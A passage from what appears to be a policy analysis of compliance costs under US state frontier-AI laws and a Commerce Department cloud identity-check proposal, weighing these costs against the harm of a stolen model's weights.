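In this example, the three further laws double the developer's bill, but only $0.6 million, or 15 per cent of the total, comes from having separate laws, through expenses such as legal advice on another statute and another set of forms. The other $1.4 million of the increase pays for things that California doesn't require, such as the audit. A single law with all the same duties would still cost the developer $3.4 million. The FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly audit, so replacing the Illinois law with it would not remove that expense.

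Opponents of state laws sometimes make an argument that implies even smaller savings. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that companies nationwide will have to follow the strictest state's rules. If he is right, a developer needs only one compliance programme, and each milder law adds little to its cost. It may still be wrong for California to set policy for the whole country, but that objection is about who makes the rules, not about compliance costs. Thierer also argued that the costs of state frontier laws would outweigh any local benefits, but he did not put a figure on either.

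The formula leaves out contradictions between laws. If two laws require incompatible custody logs, the developer may have to run a separate system for each, and *s* can become negative. At *s* = −0.5, for example, a further law would cost $3 million, more than the first law did.

The formula also omits the cost of legal uncertainty. None of the three states defines "unreleased" weights, so a cautious developer may pay for advice and then protect more than the law requires. It may also spend money preparing for New York's law and then have Congress override it. In a letter about SB 53, CCIA and two other business groups objected that a paperwork error could lead to a $1 million fine, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Each additional law creates another chance of such a fine.

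### Large developers and small clouds

A frontier developer can afford these sums. The $4 million in the example is about 2.4 per cent of Heron's training cost, and 0.8 per cent of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the states' full duties begin. Smaller developers are exempt from most of the duties. CCIA's president says that duplicate rules burden small businesses most, but in its letter on SB 53 the group criticised the revenue test for leaving out small companies that could build dangerous models. Removing the test would close that gap but impose the full duties on those companies.

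Identity checks would cost small cloud providers and resellers more per customer, because much of the cost is fixed. Under the Commerce Department's low assumptions, a reseller with 100 new foreign customers a year would pay about $182 for each. A large provider with 100,000 would pay about $40 for each, even under the high assumptions for its other costs. About 99 per cent of the telecommunications resellers that the department counted have fewer than 500 employees.

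The U.S. Department of Commerce's proposal would reduce this disadvantage by letting a reseller adopt its main provider's identification programme. The reseller would not have to design its own programme but would still have to check its own customers. A compute threshold would spare small resellers more of the work, but would miss a customer who rented one server to run a stolen model.

Surveys of small businesses are mostly about AI laws other than custody rules. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65 per cent of small businesses are concerned about rising legal and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. These businesses use AI but don't train frontier models, and few would ever hold Heron's weights, so custody rules would hardly affect them.

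### What the money would buy

The Commerce Department said it lacked the data to precisely value the benefits of its cloud proposal. Analysts can still calculate how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. If someone could do $1 billion of damage with a stolen copy of Heron, spending $4 million a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of that loss by 0.4 percentage points.

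The same test gives very different results for the cloud proposal depending on which cost estimate is used. At $171.7 million a year, the proposal would have to prevent one $1 billion loss about every six years. At $2.4 million a year, the estimate for the core providers alone, preventing one such loss about every 400 years would be enough. The second target looks much easier to meet, but there is no good measurement of how often identity checks would stop an attack. Custody logs have the same problem, because a log reduces harm only if somebody reads it in time and acts on it.

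Developers may also spend too little on security if left to themselves, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, such as the patients of a hospital under attack. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly out of a related concern that competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. In a letter quoted by the California Legislature, the company said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. This suggests publishing a framework costs them little extra, but it is weaker evidence about the cost of logging every copy of the weights, which SB 53 does not require.

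The companies that keep the records would receive some of the benefits. If Anthropic had had reliable records of its users' nationality, it might have kept serving its American customers during the June 2026 shutdown, though it would first have had to pay to collect those records.
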